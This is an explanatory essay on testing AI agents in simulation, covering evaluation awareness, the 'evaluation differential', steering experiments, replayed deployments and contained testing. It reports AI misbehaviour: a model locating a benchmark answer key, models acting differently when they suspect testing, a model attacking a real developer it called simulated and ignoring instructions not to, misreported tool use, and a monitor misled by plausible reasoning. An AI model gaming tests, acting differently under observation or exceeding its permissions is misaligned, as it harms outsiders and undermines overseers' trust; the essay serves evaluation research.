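| Each name belongs to one person | two clients are called Maria Silva | search the company's address book for duplicate names |
| The mailbox is small and tidy | it holds 40,000 messages and six versions of the quote | let the agent prepare drafts from a real mailbox, without permission to send |
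| The employee names the client and the file | the request is "send Maria the new numbers" | have employees make requests in their own words |
| Incoming mail contains only information | an outsider's message instructs the agent to forward files | have colleagues send such messages to a test account |
| The right attachment means success | the message also quotes another client's prices | have employees read a random sample of drafts |

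The 300 passes show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of requests like those in the test. But if the real server loses the confirmation after 1% of deliveries and the agent always resends the message, 500 requests a day will produce about five duplicates. The mock server never loses a confirmation, so running the test a million times would not reveal the problem.

Adding timeouts to the mock server helps only if they work like the real ones. Suppose the mock server discards a message whenever the request to send it times out. An agent trained on this server will learn to send the message again, which is the correct response there. On the real server, the first copy may have arrived, so the agent would do better to check the sent folder before resending. A test with the wrong kind of timeout could therefore make the agent worse, even though it appears more realistic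 than a test with no timeouts.

Most of these checks take little effort, and the check for duplicate names doesn't involve the agent. In this respect, agents are easier to test than cars, because a test mailbox on the real server is much closer to actual use than a soft dummy on a track.

### Scenario coverage and restricted permissions

The list of assumptions was manageable because the claim concerned one task. For a general agent, nobody can draw up the equivalent list of scenarios. A car's operational design domain limits its roads, speeds and weather, and the car's controls are the steering, accelerator and brakes. An agent with 20 tools can call them in about ten trillion different sequences over ten steps, without counting differences in what it writes in each call. Testing every pair of parameter values doesn't help either, because that method needs a finite list of parameters. Singh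 and colleagues started from successful attempts because it is hard to list in advance what an agent depends on.

Li, Hays and colleagues' method for bounding the probability of new failures does not need such a list, but in its basic form it needs test tasks drawn from the same distribution as the real ones. Employees who find that an agent handles quotes well will start asking it to negotiate contracts, so the agent's success changes the distribution of real tasks.

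A developer can choose not to release a general agent. The company could allow the office agent only to send quotes, and test that thoroughly. This approach is sound as far as permissions are concerned. A carmaker can't control the weather, but a company can set its mail server to refuse every message to an address outside the client list, whatever the agent attempts. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic still gave the agent no means of paying, so a person had to approve each purchase. A human reviewer at Andon Labs also stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms on behalf of a vending business.

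However, limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from failures more than it reduces their number. The shop agent lost money through discounts, but any shopkeeper needs some control over prices. Requiring human approval is safer, but as a person has to read more messages, the agent saves less work and the person is more likely to miss something.

Restricting an agent's tasks makes test coverage measurable again, but only coverage of tasks and tools. The returns desk in τ-bench is a narrow job with a written policy, yet the agent's success rate was up to 14 percentage points higher with simulated customers than with people. When Singh and colleagues made a single change to the computer and kept each task's instructions the same, average success fell by 16 to 31 points. Even a company that restricts its agent to sending quotes therefore has to test it with real employees, and test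 it again whenever the mail system changes.

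## When an agent judges whether its environment is real

Simulation testing ordinarily assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. A company's results still depend on this assumption about the agent even after the company has corrected its mock mail server, simulated users and grader. The assumption seems safe for the braking software, which works from speed and distance and should start braking at the same point in a simulator, on a track and on a road.

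A policy can respond to anything it observes, including signs of a test. For example, software could start braking 20 m from a soft dummy or a computer-generated obstacle, but only 10 m from a real car. It would stop in time in every simulated run and every track run, then hit a real car on a dry road at about 30 km/h. Matched simulator and track runs would agree perfectly, because both are tests.

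### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Volkswagen sold some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the agency's notice of violation, which lists some of the software's inputs: the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen called the settings for the test the "dyno calibration" and the other settings the "road calibration". "Dyno" is short for dynamometer, the set of rollers on which a car drives during the test.

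Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. Those passes had legal force because every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the EPA, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such "defeat devices", according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). One way to look for them is to change something that shouldn't affect emissions, such as turning the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers, and see whether emissions change.

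Volkswagen's software recognized the test because someone had programmed it to, so an investigator with the code could find the rule and list its inputs. A language model can infer from cues that it is being tested, even if nobody wrote a rule for doing so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The questions were extremely specific and combined many conditions. The model guessed that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Nobody can list in advance all the cues a model will pick up, or predict whether it will then behave better, worse or no differently.

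### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test can overstate its harmful behaviour. A model that suspects the tester is judging its conduct may instead behave better than usual, so the test can understate that behaviour.

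Testers can search a model's output and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test.

These measures often disagree. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that probes separated tests from ordinary use better than the models' own answers did in nearly every case it examined. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal and stated awareness do not necessarily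 rise and fall together, although pushing a model's internal activity towards the "test" side makes it mention tests more often.

A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so its stated reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it does. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked as closer to an upper bound. Developers also often provide only a summary of the reasoning, or none. A remark about a test doesn't always mean the model believes it is in one, since the model may raise the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as if the situation were real.

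Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore put the difference in behaviour first. If P_T is how often a model does something in test-like conditions and P_D how often it does the same thing in conditions like those of ordinary use, the evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D.

Averaging over both kinds of condition hides this difference. Suppose half the tasks look like tests. One agent leaks data in 5% of tasks of either kind, and another leaks in 10% of the ordinary-looking tasks but in none of the test-like ones. Both average 5%, but the second will leak twice as often in use. Using only test-like tasks would be worse, because the second agent would get a perfect score.

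### Changing what the model believes

Suspicious models behave better, but this does not prove that suspicion is the cause, since scenarios that look artificial might also make good behaviour easy. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being evaluated. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour increased substantially when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation.

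The same researchers also trained models to avoid covert behaviour. The training reduced it in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the reduction may have come from recognizing tests. The experiments don't measure the rate of covert behaviour after release, because even the runs without reasoning about being tested were evaluations.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, a technique called steering. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, researchers steered a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along the direction that separates tests from ordinary use. Steering towards ordinary use lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards tests raised it by the same amount, the reverse of what OpenAI and Apollo found. Random changes had no such effect. Awareness of being tested doesn't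 necessarily improve behaviour, and a tester can't correct for it without knowing whether it makes that particular model safer or riskier.

Steering is also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the direction for "test" may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. Steering would then change refusals directly, regardless of how the model represents its environment. Intervening on the written reasoning avoids this overlap, but suppressing a passage about a test could also remove other considerations.

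### The task and the environment as causes

A model may suspect that its environment is simulated because the task is unusual or because the surroundings look fake. Only the second cause is a fault in the simulation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues separated the two. They gave models the role of research assistant in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers used Petri, a program in which a second language model simulates the user and the tool results, and added the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's real programming assistant.

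To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took ordinary tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and ran similar ones in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. With the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could tell which transcript came from the test, often citing the high stakes. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

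Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test. If the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the evaluation differential may be close to zero. This is a good argument for tasks a model meets regularly, but it is harder to apply to sabotage. Models probably don't yet get opportunities for sabotage in real use, and a real opportunity might contain a cue that no tester thought to simulate. None of the four models sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do so only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

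### Replaying real conversations

Another approach starts with real conversations instead of invented ones. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that OpenAI had tried on four of its releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
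2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with automatic graders.
4. Use these rates as predictions, and compare them with the rates in real conversations after release.

The users' messages are real, so they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with traditional tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

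| Measure of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| a separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| the model reasons that someone is testing its conduct | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in tests of conduct |
| the model reasons about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Many of the real conversations that the classifier misclassified as tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

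The predictions were useful but uneven. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave predictions for, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Across 60 rates, the predicted and real values had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

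As with robots, the correlation was high but some errors were still large. For GPT-5.4, the worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, simulation did about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation did better on 8 of the 11 types of behavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before release which types those will be.

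Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the simulation, so the users' messages were identical. They estimate that in a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying old conversations, like ordinary simulated driving, is unlikely to reveal very rare failures, and it can't show what users will ask of a model with new abilities.

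Agents that use tools are harder to simulate this way. If the new model opens a file that the old one didn't, the recording has no result to return. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the missing results, with and without access to the original conversation, the program files as they were at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only network services. They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might do better.

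### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Ordinary conversations rarely include the dangerous situations testers most want to examine, so they still have to invent some. In a September 2026 paper, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two methods of making such scenarios more convincing. In the first, critique refinement, the simulating model drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticizes whatever looks artificial. The simulator then revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. The second method runs the tested model inside a real agent program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the traffic so that the simulator still controls what the model sees.

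One measure of a simulation's realism is how often the tested model, shown a simulated and a real transcript, ranks the simulated one as more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | All scenarios, original | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, original | In a real agent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
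| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but all four models still recognize most of the tests. In the coding scenarios, only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. The unusual tasks don't fully explain the remaining gap. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated ordinary programming sessions from their first messages, the best single method still scored below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The older models in Souly and colleagues' experiment performed close to chance on a similar comparison. The two experiments used different transcripts and questions, so comparing them doesn't measure a trend, but a simulation that convinced an older model needs to be checked again with newer ones.

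Greater realism also changed what the tests measured, because a message that looks more natural may no longer create the situation the tester wanted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scenarios' adherence to their original purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. The copy of GPT-5.5 that gave the feedback considered the test's purpose in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

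The more realistic scenarios were less blunt, and the models responded differently. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused obvious harm, more often went along with it when it was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour, partly because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked drastic actions such as emailing a regulator. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible may do better to use the same amount of computing on longer tests, which produced more concerning behaviour but were easier for the models to recognize as tests.

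### Awareness in robot control

Language models can also control robots, and a simulated kitchen gives them plenty of reason to suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in November 2026. Each task pairs an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the model is asked to make a buffer solution from two bottles, which turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The settings range from a chat about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Models carried out the dangerous action in 14% of the chat episodes and 47% of the episodes with the arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models.

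In early versions, a hazard at the start often made models suspect a test, so Alt placed one or two harmless tasks before it. In the final version, among episodes with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of continuous-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted dangerously in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused this difference, the simulation would understate how often the model acts dangerously in a real laboratory.

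The comparison doesn't show that suspecting a test makes models behave more safely, because suspicion was more common in the settings where models were already safer. Across all six models, 21% of single-answer episodes and 43% of continuous-control episodes were unsafe, and models suspected a test in 19% and 6% of them, respectively. Even if suspicion had no effect within either setting, combining the settings would give 24% unsafe episodes with suspicion and 29% without. The difference is larger for DeepSeek, but its unsafe rate also varies more between settings, from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm.

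Alt concludes that awareness did not systematically influence the outcome. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the bleach into the acid, and did so. A model can therefore recognize a test and still misjudge what the tester wants. There is also little evidence for the other models, because the GPT models seldom returned reasoning and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, none of which mentioned a test.

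### Real people taken for simulated ones

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people or systems as part of a test. This became a practical problem in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their agents had reached real targets. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Later reports covered an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, an outside evaluation of a Meta model, and a Google model that gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite all of these as evidence that the problem affects more than one developer. They single out Anthropic's incidents and UK AISI's own as cases in which models wrongly stated that their targets were simulated.

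In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

In the November follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to a point just before the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The original summaries had described real people as simulated, so the model could later treat its own wrong guess as fact. The researchers removed this wording and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with every tool result simulated, or asked it directly about the developer.

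With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When asked only whether the developer was real, three models clearly showed this contradiction.

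Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. It pointed out that he used AI programming tools, but many real developers do too. It argued that an exercise must have a solution, so the route it had found must be part of the exercise. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The investigators catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model complete a task.

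If so, a model's stated belief about its surroundings may be a result of what it is trying to do rather than the reason for doing it. The statement is also weak evidence because signs of simulation awareness can appear during real work. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of such use of a model inside the company.

### Interpreting the follow-up tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took an attack on an outsider to its last stage, and the share in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

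| Model | Attacked an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The two kinds of suspicion make these figures hard to compare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right that the tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the outsiders were real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing this kind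 of test.

One recommendation is for testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, since models have also said that real people were simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognizes a test, because it may have behaved well only for the test. Following both rules helps testers avoid underestimating the risk, but it doesn't tell them how often the model will fail in use.

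### Realism without real harm

We learn more from realistic tests, and the obvious way to make a test realistic is to connect it to real systems. But Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose, because the model could cause the leaks and damage they want to predict during the test itself.

However, what an agent sees is partly separate from what it can change. Recorded conversations, copies of real program files and a real agent program make a test more convincing without giving the agent any power over outsiders. If the office agent can draft messages but not send them, for example, the tester learns which message it would choose, but not how a client would answer or what the agent would do next. To learn that, the tester needs a simulated client or a real person who has agreed to take part.

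The boundary has to hold even if the agent tries to cross it. Järviniemi and colleagues call for monitoring and for environments in which models can't act outside the permitted scope. A monitor may fail if it relies on the agent's explanation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor, which checked records afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor should therefore check where each action goes, whatever reason the agent gives.

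As simulations become harder to distinguish from the real world, an agent's judgement that "this is only a test" becomes less reliable, and better containment does not solve this problem. An agent that attacks whenever it is 99% sure its target is simulated will, if that confidence is accurate, hit a real person about once in every hundred attacks. Agents therefore need to stay within their permissions whatever they believe about their surroundings. Testers can check for this by running the same task with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, while keeping every version contained.

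Some dangerous behaviour will remain impossible to test under fully real conditions. If an agent might attack outsiders, a contained test that the agent may recognize is better than a realistic one that exposes people who never agreed to take part. However, a tester who sees no attacks in contained scenarios can report only that the agent made none there and how often it appeared to recognize the scenarios as tests, not that it will make none in use.
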